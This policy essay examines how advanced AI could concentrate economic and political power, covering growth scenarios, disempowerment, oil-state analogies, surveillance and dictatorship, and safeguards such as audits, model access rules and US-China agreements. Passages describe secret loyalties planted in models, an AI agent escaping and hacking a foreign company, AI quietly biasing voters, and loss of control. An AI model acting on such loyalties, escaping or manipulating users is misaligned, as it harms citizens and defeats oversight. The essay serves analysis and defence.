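The RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people completely, including in research, and companies can make more agents by buying more computing power. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, such as how many agents a given amount of computing power could support.

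Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year, barely faster than the 1.8% Sytsma expected without AI. Agent World grew by an average of 5.8%, but a few extreme simulations raised that average, and the median was 4.6%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. In about 2% of simulations, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World because its agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

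The table sets these results beside those of the other scenarios.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Growth | Work and wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, slow automation | Machines take over 1% of remaining tasks a year | About 2% a year | Wages keep rising |
| Korinek and Suh, 20 years | Machines learn every task in 20 years | Eventually 18% a year | Wages rise slightly, then collapse |
| Sytsma, Tool World | AI only helps people | 2.0% a year | Not estimated |
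| Sytsma, Agent World | AI can replace people | 5.8% a year | Not estimated |
| 80,000 Hours, Apex AI | One American company leads from 2029 | US economy triples by 2035 | Unemployment rises |

Only the Apex AI scenario depends on a single leader. In it, if the tripling starts in 2029, the American economy grows by about 20% a year, far faster than the average for Agent World, while other countries stagnate. The scenario illustrates what could happen, and its growth rate doesn't come from a model. Sytsma's model has no rival countries or companies, so it cannot show whether followers would catch up.

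Agent World is also optimistic because Sytsma assumes that the AI is safe and that the economy adapts without crises or lasting mass unemployment. The model always gives 35% of income to capital and 65% to labour, but in Agent World "labour" includes the AI agents. If agents did four-fifths of the work, people would get 13% of income. Their total pay would be about 29% lower than in Tool World, even though the economy would be 3.55 times as large. The agents' 52% would presumably go to whoever owned them.

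### The case for gradual adjustment

All these changes would be much easier to handle if they took decades. If people work for about 40 years, roughly half of the workers in an occupation retire within 20 years. Employers could halve the number of jobs in that time without dismissing anybody, but in three years they could cut only about 7.5% that way. The government in the tax example could raise its tax on capital from 15% to 22.5% over 20 years by adding less than half a percentage point a year. To do so in three years, it would have to add 2.5 points a year, probably against fierce opposition from the people whose incomes were growing fastest.

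The employment evidence fits the start of a gradual change, since firms have mostly hired fewer young people and kept the workers they had. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adopt new technology slowly and most economists' modest growth forecasts also support this view. A gradual change would still cause hardship, and if firms shrink by not replacing people who leave, most of it would fall on young people while older workers keep their jobs.

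Expert forecasts are weak evidence that the change will be slow. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so much of that 69-year difference probably comes from the wording. AI has also improved faster than most forecasters expected, so the later date is especially unreliable.

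An intelligence explosion would be the biggest threat to gradual adjustment because it could, within months, produce AI able to do most office work. Firms that already used AI could switch to the new model without building anything. Physical work would change more slowly because automating it would require building robots. Office workers might therefore lose their jobs years before the economy had enough new machines to raise demand for other kinds of human work, as happens in Korinek and Suh's fourth simulation.

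Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could greatly benefit workers but would reduce output somewhat. Few governments would want to give up that output. In Sytsma's model, getting self-replicating agents a month earlier is worth about 5% of a year's national income, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. A single leader could slow down without losing its market to a rival, whereas competing companies would each have a strong reason to keep going. But the same leader could replace workers faster than anyone could prepare for, and nobody else could force it to slow down.

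## What political upheaval could follow?

If AI did most of the work, ordinary people would lose political influence as well as wages. In the leading country, the first result would probably be a voter revolt, a mild version of which took place in 2026. Countries without advanced AI could lose the export jobs that help pay for their imports and armies. An actor whose AI also did the work of officials, soldiers and journalists might stay in power far longer than past dictators.

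### Why governments need their people

Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Officials can work slowly, taxpayers can hide income and soldiers can refuse to fire, so even a ruler who doesn't care about the public has to keep much of it reasonably content. In 1990 the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to AI. People influence a government by voting, but also because it cannot run without them. The paper suggests that this need for people may matter even more than the vote, and that people overlook it because every government so far has had it. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did most of the policing, a government could ignore its voters much more easily.

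People could lose control without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, a ministry automates to save money, and an army automates because its rival has. Unlike a coup, which has plotters to catch and a moment when they break the law, this process may be legal and even popular at every step. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control this way even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

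They also warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could backfire because people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer needed their taxes. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the problem.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxes on its people's work. Such a government has little incentive to educate its citizens, and Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government and large company in the same position. They think power would go to the people who own or tax the AI. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that power could pass to AI systems that no human really directs.

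Both works rely heavily on competition, which a single leader might not face. A government far ahead of its rivals could afford to support people it didn't need. Drago and Laine, who expect several AI powers instead of one, answer that people could then do nothing if the ruler or a successor turned out to be corrupt.

### What oil has done to democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In his 2001 article, he suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces.

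Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Oil-rich dictatorships may differ from democracies in many other ways, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using records from as far back as 1800. They found no sign that oil or minerals promoted dictatorship in the long run, and some signs of the opposite. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit.

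If Ross and Andersen are right, the harm comes from money that reaches the government without passing through its citizens' hands. AI profits might do the same, but only if the government could tax or own the AI. The "curse" is a tendency that economists and political scientists still argue about, so the comparison with AI can't be any more certain.

Oil states with similar incomes have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

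Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of most Gulf monarchies largely to the rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine expect surveillance to expose nearly every serious threat early and cheap drones to defeat armed uprisings, so a ruler with advanced AI would have much less to fear and less reason to provide for the population.

Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country is still a healthy democracy. It had honest courts and a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

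That is encouraging for countries that are democracies when advanced AI arrives. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and engineers. No oil state has been able to function entirely without people's work, so none of this research tests what would happen if a government could.

### Armies and the vote

Military service and political rights are less closely linked than Tilly's argument might imply. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after more than three years of war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union raised enormous armies without giving their soldiers a real vote, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

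Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone afterwards. So rights can outlast one of the needs that helped create them. Similarly, few retired people work or fight, yet governments spend heavily on pensions because retirees vote.

These cases are evidence against a quick collapse of democracy, but weaker evidence about the long run, because Britain and the United States still needed workers and taxpayers after they stopped needing conscripts. Retired people also have working children, and most workers hope to retire one day. AI could remove the needs for conscripts, workers and taxpayers within a few years of one another.

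### Backlash in the leading country

Many Americans already dislike AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Among people under 30, 65% called it bad. Of all respondents, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Fewer, 33%, saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction.

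Dislike of AI has not yet made it a political priority for most people. The same poll found people evenly split on whether AI was good for them personally. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that a majority of Americans use AI at least once a day. Only 16% named it as a policy priority in September, though that was more than double the share in December.

Datacentres attract much of the anger at AI. Seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In November's midterm elections, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to rein in datacentres (Arria 2026, *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*). Democrats won control of Congress. Well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

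ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported tighter rules for datacentres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned datacentres, but the subject was not among the top issues for most voters.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as supporters of rapid AI adoption. This is weak evidence that they lost their seats because of AI, since it was a bad election for Republicans generally and the article doesn't compare them with Republicans who won. The ballot measures are better evidence because people were voting directly on datacentres.

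Street protests over AI are still small. About 1,000 people marched in London on 21 November for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Hundreds marched there on 5 December, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Pull The Plug objected to "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" in its invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*. A San Francisco protest in September drew about two dozen people, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

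Support can grow suddenly, however. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people joined the British Pause AI campaign over a few days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings about human extinction. The campaign's first protest, in 2023, had two participants.

Limits on datacentres could slow an AI company, but many objections to datacentres are about electricity prices and water, which a company could address by paying for its own power station or building elsewhere. Such limits also don't settle who is allowed to command the best model. They could protect a leading company that already had its datacentres by stopping rivals from building theirs.

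*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The midterms give this criticism some support, since people who still have jobs and votes can interrupt that progress. But they may wait too long, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. If wages collapsed as suddenly as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations, public anger might peak just after strikes had stopped being effective.

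Anger could also bring to power leaders who would use AI to dominate everyone else, as Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic, warns in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026). He describes a meeting in Washington in September where Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing strategist, spoke one after the other. In his reading, both said that a few corrupt oligarchs have captured the government. A politician could win an election on that message, take the AI from the oligarchs and keep it under personal command. Voters might then find that politician harder to remove than the oligarchs.

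### Countries without advanced AI

About 1.8 million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, which bring in around 8% of the country's income. If an American company pays $15,000 a year for a worker in Manila and could get the same work from an AI for $5,000, it could replace the worker even if few companies in the Philippines used AI. Office work for foreign customers could therefore disappear long before robots became cheap enough to replace Filipino farm workers.

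Poor countries have escaped poverty, and perhaps dictatorship, by selling their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues say the need to invest in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. A poor country that could no longer sell its people's work might lose this path to democracy as well as the income.

If a country loses its export earnings, its government could fall much sooner than the leading country's. It may be unable to import enough fuel and food or pay its soldiers. This kind of economic crisis preceded Ghana's 1981 coup. Countries with large foreign debts would be most at risk. Some governments might survive on aid from the leading country, which could then choose which ones to save.

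Rich countries without advanced AI would be more likely to become dependent than to collapse. If German hospitals and tax offices ran on one American company's AI, the US government could ask for a trade concession without making a threat, because the German government would know how much harm losing access would do. Germany would still have goods to bargain with, as the Netherlands would with its chipmaking machines, but it would lose bargaining power if the US could use AI to make those goods itself.

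Minerals would remain valuable, but they might help a government more than its people. Drago and Laine note that the Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, while an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A leader needing cobalt could make a deal with whoever controlled the mines and use robots to dig.

For now, competition limits what any AI supplier can demand from a country. It doesn't protect call-centre workers, whose jobs are at risk from any AI that can do their work, whoever makes it.

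### When one AI chooses the facts

Voters can resist only if enough of them learn what is happening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar says her big worry is that society will lose the ability to understand events, either because they move too fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse everyone else. She imagines an America that still holds elections, where AI systems run by technology companies help parties choose their candidates. The candidates compete over who will give voters the most generous handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

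A small bias in the AI's answers could change who wins an election without most users noticing. Suppose 60% of voters ask the same AI about politics, and it persuades one in fifty of them to switch from one party to the other. Then 1.2% of all voters switch, which changes the gap between the parties by 2.4 percentage points, enough to decide many close elections.

An AI can give each person a different answer in private, which makes it harder for critics to quote than state television, which sends everyone the same message. People planning a protest, much like Singh's officers during a coup, each want to know whether the others will join. If an AI told every unhappy citizen that hardly anyone else was unhappy, many might stay at home.

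Journalists could look for bias by asking the AI the same question from hundreds of user accounts, and comparing the answers of competing AIs could reveal what each one left out. But a bias that appeared only in rare circumstances might escape such tests, as the narrow loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's experiment did. If one company's AI also wrote the news and ranked the search results, people would have few independent sources to check its answers against.

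### How long could such rule last?

Most dictators who fall do so because people close to them turn against them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined how 303 dictators lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
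| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The first three rows cover 88% of the cases, and AI could make all three kinds of removal much harder. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials whose owner really controlled them would not take bribes, build their own followings or refuse orders on principle. A ruler with such officials and an army of obedient machines would have few insiders to fear.

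AI could also make watching the public much cheaper. Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy* that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people near the end of the regime. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 6 million watchers. This number is within the range of AI workers that Davidson and colleagues think the largest AI company could run in 2030. AI watchers would also never tire or secretly sympathise with a dissident.

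China provides some evidence that such surveillance works. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Local protests are much easier to stop than a revolution, but revolutions often start with them.

AI would only partly solve a dictator's problem with bad information. During China's Great Leap Forward, frightened officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI could have checked the fields by satellite and reported the real harvests. But people who know they are under constant surveillance hide what they think, a ruler who disliked honest reports could retrain the AI to give more pleasant ones, and even a ruler with perfect information could still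 pursue a terrible idea.

Death is a harder problem for a dictator. Stalin's heirs released more than a million prisoners within months of his death, and Mao's successors soon abandoned much of his economic policy. An AI could guard a chosen heir or keep enforcing the dead ruler's instructions. But anyone who can change those instructions becomes the new ruler and may want something quite different. If nobody can change them, the AI has to interpret them, because no set of instructions covers every situation, and it is then doubtful whether any human still rules.

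Members of a ruling group, each with their own AI agents, could also turn on one another. This might bring down a ruler without giving the public more influence. If a regime ran everything on copies of one model, a single flaw or successful hack could disable its police, army and tax office at the same time.

Foreign rivals would remain a danger unless the ruler dominated the whole world. Competition once rewarded freer societies, because industrial economies needed educated people who could think for themselves, but Drago and Laine fear that AI will end this advantage. A dictatorship might then keep up with its rivals indefinitely, though this is a guess, because nobody has seen a government that didn't need people. AI could more plausibly keep a regime in power for several generations than forever.

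### How AI could strengthen citizens

Page also describes a future in which AI gives citizens more power over politicians. Anyone could ask an AI whether a minister's claim was true and whether the minister had said the opposite last year. Today, checking this takes time and expertise. If politicians expected thousands of voters to check their claims within minutes, they might make fewer false ones.

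There is some evidence for this. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to investigate political questions became better at telling true information from false, though an ordinary internet search helped about as much. In 2016, activists in Brazil launched a project whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results. It lets a few volunteers do work that would otherwise take a large staff.

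Page's hopeful scenario depends on each person's AI serving that person, and on competition and transparency keeping AI companies from slanting the answers. A single company or government far ahead of the others would be in the best position to break these conditions. For example, it could let everyone check the opposition's expenses but leave out its own without telling them.

Knowledge helps citizens only if they can act on it. A voter who learns from an AI that the government has broken the law still needs a judge who will hear the case or an election that can remove the government. Today's democracies have both, and Norway's experience suggests that courts and elections protect people best if they are already strong when the new wealth arrives.

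## What could keep control of the most capable AI divided?

Outside audits, competing suppliers and wide access to the best models could together make it much harder for one group to take over, though no single measure would keep control divided. Most of these measures need to be in place before anyone is far ahead, because a company or government with a large lead could ignore a new rule. *AI-Enabled Coups* has the most detailed list of measures. Work on the problem is at an early stage, and 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people doing it and says nobody knows yet what works.

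### Audits and limits inside a company

An audit is the main way to catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who can only question a model will probably miss it, so Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the training data, the model's internal workings, the code and the history of changes to the code. A company could volunteer this access, or a legislature could require it. To protect trade secrets, an AI could read the confidential material and answer the auditors' questions about it, though the auditors would have to trust that AI. The audit could fail if the company's AI were so far ahead that no outsider had the tools to check it.

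Companies can also make it harder to plant a loyalty in a model by dividing the work. One team could write the rules for the model's behaviour, another could turn them into training data and a third could train the model, with a second person reviewing all the code. A plotter would then need accomplices. This protection disappears if AI systems that obey the chief executive do every team's work, so Davidson and colleagues want different people to stay in charge of different stages even when AI could run them all.

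After training, the company can compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and give copies to several outsiders. An army could then check that the model in its drones is the one the auditors approved. But a matching fingerprint doesn't rule out a hidden loyalty the auditors missed. Researchers also retrain models often, and each retrained model needs a new audit.

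An executive might be able to get AI's help with a coup by using a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, even if the model had no secret loyalty. A company could avoid making such versions, or make them only for particular tests and then delete them. It could also record what the model was asked and require several people to approve each use. A regulator could compare those records with how much the company's chips had been running, since activity the records didn't explain would be a warning sign.

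The most senior people are the hardest to restrain because they can order exceptions to safeguards. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest having a team try, under realistic conditions, to get hold of an unrestricted model and plant a secret loyalty. If the team succeeds, the safeguards are too weak, but failure is only mildly reassuring because a real chief executive would have more authority and time.

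### What developers' rules say about seizing power

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. It forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy, even if Anthropic asks it to. Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, it should consider whether the person gained the power fairly, whether courts or voters can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

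OpenAI's rules are less specific about coups. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The 2025 version of its Model Spec, the equivalent of Anthropic's constitution, rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode people's participation in civic life.

These rules could block a coup by an outsider who uses the ordinary commercial model, and anyone can test them by asking that model for help. They are much weaker against the company, which wrote them and can change them. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model built for an army might be one of these exceptions, and would be the most dangerous of them.

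Even a model that follows its rules may not recognise preparations for a coup, because much of the work looks like ordinary lobbying or security work and no single conversation may reveal the plan. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies review how each person uses the model over many sessions, and that the model alert independent people if someone asks it to help with a coup. Reviewing records afterwards would help much less in an army, where obeying one bad order could be enough to enable a coup.

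Cotra wants governments to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly training the models otherwise. The proposal is meant for a company whose AI already works throughout the police and army. A third party would have to verify compliance, presumably through the kind of audit described above.

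Her rule would do less to stop a president. An elected leader who controls the legislature can change the law, and one who has filled the courts with loyalists can decide what it means. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. Davidson and colleagues point out that planting a secret loyalty in an AI may not break any law, so the rules would have to ban it separately. In a constitutional crisis, two officials would normally give an AI contradictory accounts of what the law requires, and Davidson and colleagues see no clear answer to what it should do then.

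### Selling the best model

Cotra also proposes requiring a company to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants to buy it. This would prevent a few executives from having exclusive access to the best AI. Rivals could use the leader's model for their own research, and a government could use it to check the leader's work. A legislature would have to pass the rule, and inspectors would have to compare the models running in the company's datacentres with those on sale.

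A company could obey this rule and still keep nearly all the benefit. For example, a company with enough chips to run 1 million AI workers could sell the use of 10,000 and keep 990,000 for itself, or set a price that hardly anyone could pay. The rule would therefore also need to cover quantity and price.

Timing would be another difficulty. If the company had three months to test each model before selling it, and capability doubled every month, its internal model would always be eight times as capable as the one on sale. Without that delay, it would have to sell untested models.

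Some models are also too dangerous to sell to everyone. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos, a general-purpose model that is very good at finding security flaws, without also selling it to everyone, including criminals. Davidson and colleagues would instead vary access according to what the AI can do.

| What the AI is good at | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Only a few, with several government bodies overseeing them |
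| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, otherwise people from all political parties, auditors and foreign governments |

This is safer than selling everything, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender. One general model may also be good at all four, and the company would then have to restrict what each customer could do with it.

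### Suppliers, contracts and legislatures

A government that buys AI from several independent companies is harder for any one of them to capture. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of being secretly loyal to somebody. An army with one supplier then has a 10% chance of being completely compromised. With three suppliers, the chance that all are compromised falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 27%.

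More suppliers could therefore make a coup more likely if a plotter needs only part of the army and the rest does nothing, which Davidson thinks might happen. To stop such a coup, the other suppliers' machines would have to be ready to defend the constitution, and somebody would have to decide in advance who could order them to. Davidson and colleagues suggest sending military orders through several officials or requiring several high-ranking officials to approve them, and possibly letting judges veto them. These checks would also restrain a president, which having several suppliers does not. But an approval process that took an hour would be useless against incoming missiles, so an army would probably demand exceptions, and a plotter could try to use them.

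Davidson and colleagues consider contracts a particularly promising way to divide influence between companies and governments, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of this protection, because the government could stop buying Claude and look for a supplier without Anthropic's two bans. A contract can restrain a government only if every good supplier insists on similar terms. Congress could set those terms for every supplier, which would also answer Hegseth's complaint that a private company was claiming a veto over military operations.

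Legislatures and courts can check a president only if they know what the AI can do and how the government is using it. Davidson and colleagues want companies to tell legislators from all the major parties about their most capable models, including those they use only internally. Independent auditors would confirm that the information was accurate and that any secrecy was justified. Employees would have a secure way to report abuses and legal protection if they did.

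Legislators would also need AI of their own to understand what they were told. In the fictional Apex AI scenario, the officials meant to oversee the company relied on AI advisers it had built. A legislature would be safer using AI from at least two companies and keeping some human experts who could notice if all the systems were wrong.

### What the United States and China have agreed

None of these measures would reassure a foreign rival much, since a country can divide power among its own citizens and still dominate everyone else. To prevent that, countries would have to limit or share the most capable AI.

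President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

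A channel like this could stop a false alarm from leading to an attack. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could explain that it had not ordered the break-in. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would tell the other. China would also have reason to doubt the explanation, because Washington would say the same thing if it had ordered the break-in.

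Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

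Requiring human involvement could make an accidental "flash war" less likely, but it would do almost nothing to keep power divided, because one person giving orders to a million drones would meet the requirement. Compliance would also be hard to verify. An inspector could not tell by looking at a drone whether it would wait for a person's approval in wartime, and its owner could change the software in minutes.

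The United States is meanwhile trying to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. That may be sensible, but it gives China no assurance about what the United States would do with a much larger lead.

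### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what the compact should guarantee. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors should not be able to get it.

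Independent checks would be the most useful of these for keeping power divided, if the experts also looked for secret loyalties and misuse by a company's leaders. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

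The compact's core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would satisfy it. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which is much closer to what a compact against concentrated power would need. But China and Saudi Arabia, both G20 members, are unlikely to sign a text that says this.

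The G20 may also be more interested in growth. Its *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from a September meeting in North Carolina, opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks take years, British companies may have no binding rules in the meantime.

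### Limits, shared projects and guarantees

To reduce the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a treaty would need more than a promise of human control. It could also limit how many chips anyone used to train or improve AI. Inspectors could count the chips in large datacentres and check their electricity use, which would be easier than judging what a model was for. This would make a secret intelligence explosion harder, but the limit would soon become too loose as software improved. If software efficiency doubled every six months, the same chips could do 16 times as much after two years. Governments would have to lower the limit every year and agree on how fast to do so.

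Countries could also build the most capable AI together. Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which a joint committee from the United States, Britain and Canada managed the development of nuclear weapons. The precedent is discouraging, because in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement.

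British scientists learned enough from the wartime project to help build a British bomb by 1952, so the partnership did spread the technology. An AI project would spread less knowledge this way if AI did most of the research. Its members would need other protection, such as their own copies of the model and enough chips to run them. One government might still seize the project's largest datacentres, but the other members would still have the model.

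A leader could offer a rival similar protection without a shared project. It could let the rival buy its best models, or keep some chips in a neutral country that would cut off both sides if either broke the agreement. These guarantees require the leader to give up part of its lead. They also work only if it hands over something before it becomes dominant, because the rival can't rely on a promise to share afterwards, and this kind of commitment problem has led to wars. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if some global security arrangement first keeps competing powers stable. That seems right, but talks so far have produced little beyond a way for two of those powers to call each other.

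### One project or several?

Several equally capable developers can check one another. Each has experts and AI able to find a secret loyalty in another's model, and a government can drop any supplier it distrusts. But these developers also have less time to make sure their AI is safe, because any that pauses to do so may fall behind. Cotra also sees this tension, and adds that it would be hard to keep several companies level anyway.

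A central project would have no domestic rival to beat, so it could spend an extra six months on testing. It could also afford better protection against foreign thieves and have checks that private companies lack. Davidson and colleagues would have legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee such a project, and might require the legislature to approve its most senior appointments and riskiest decisions. Today's companies chose their own structures, and a handful of founders may control them.

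The case against a central project is that all these checks depend on people who can understand its work. Once the other developers had closed, nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to audit it. The government and army would rely on one supplier, so a single secret loyalty or security flaw could affect all the AI they used. A national project might not end the race, since a rival country could start its own in response.

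The choice between one project and several depends partly on how likely developers are to lose control of their AI, a danger that mostly disappears if they have solved alignment. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose one careful project has a 2% chance of losing control and each of four hurried companies has a 4% chance. If these chances are independent, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of the four loses control. Suppose also that the chance of a small group seizing power is 20% with one project and 5% with four companies.

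| | One project | Four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone loses control of an AI | 2% | 15% |
| A small group seizes power | 20% | 5% |
| Total risk if both are equally bad | 22% | 20% |
| Total risk if a seizure of power is half as bad | 12% | 17.5% |
| Risk if alignment is solved | 20% | 5% |

With these numbers, someone who thinks the two disasters are equally bad should slightly prefer four companies, and someone who thinks rule by a small group is only half as bad as the other disaster should prefer one project. The table may overstate the risk of having four companies, because if an AI escaped from one company, the other three might be able to contain it. It may also understate that risk, because an intelligence explosion could make one of four equal companies dominant when nobody had prepared to oversee it.

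Davidson and colleagues would avoid a central project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. Regardless of the numbers, starting with several companies has an advantage, because a government can merge them later if the race becomes too dangerous, whereas a single project with the best AI in the world might refuse to be split up. They also suggest a compromise in which one project trains the models and several companies adapt them and sell access. That would spread the use of AI widely, but every company's version would inherit any loyalty hidden in the original model.

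### When safeguards help someone seize power

A president could use most of these measures to gain power. Auditors need access to a company's code and training data, so if a president appointed loyal auditors, they would be well placed to make the company's AI loyal to the president too. The president could use a licensing system to shut down the one company that refused an improper order. The public might accept a nationalised project under the president's personal command because they feared a coup by a company's leader. A politician who believed that somebody was bound to seize power might decide to seize it first.

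How a country sets up these safeguards therefore matters as much as which ones it chooses. Auditors could answer to several bodies, and the opposition and the courts could choose some of the auditors. Auditors could be allowed to read a company's systems but not change them. The courts could review any decision to withdraw a licence. All this would be slower than giving one official the power to act, and in an intelligence explosion a delay of two months could be serious. So a regulator might need the power to halt a project by itself for a few weeks, after which the halt would end unless a court or legislature extended it.

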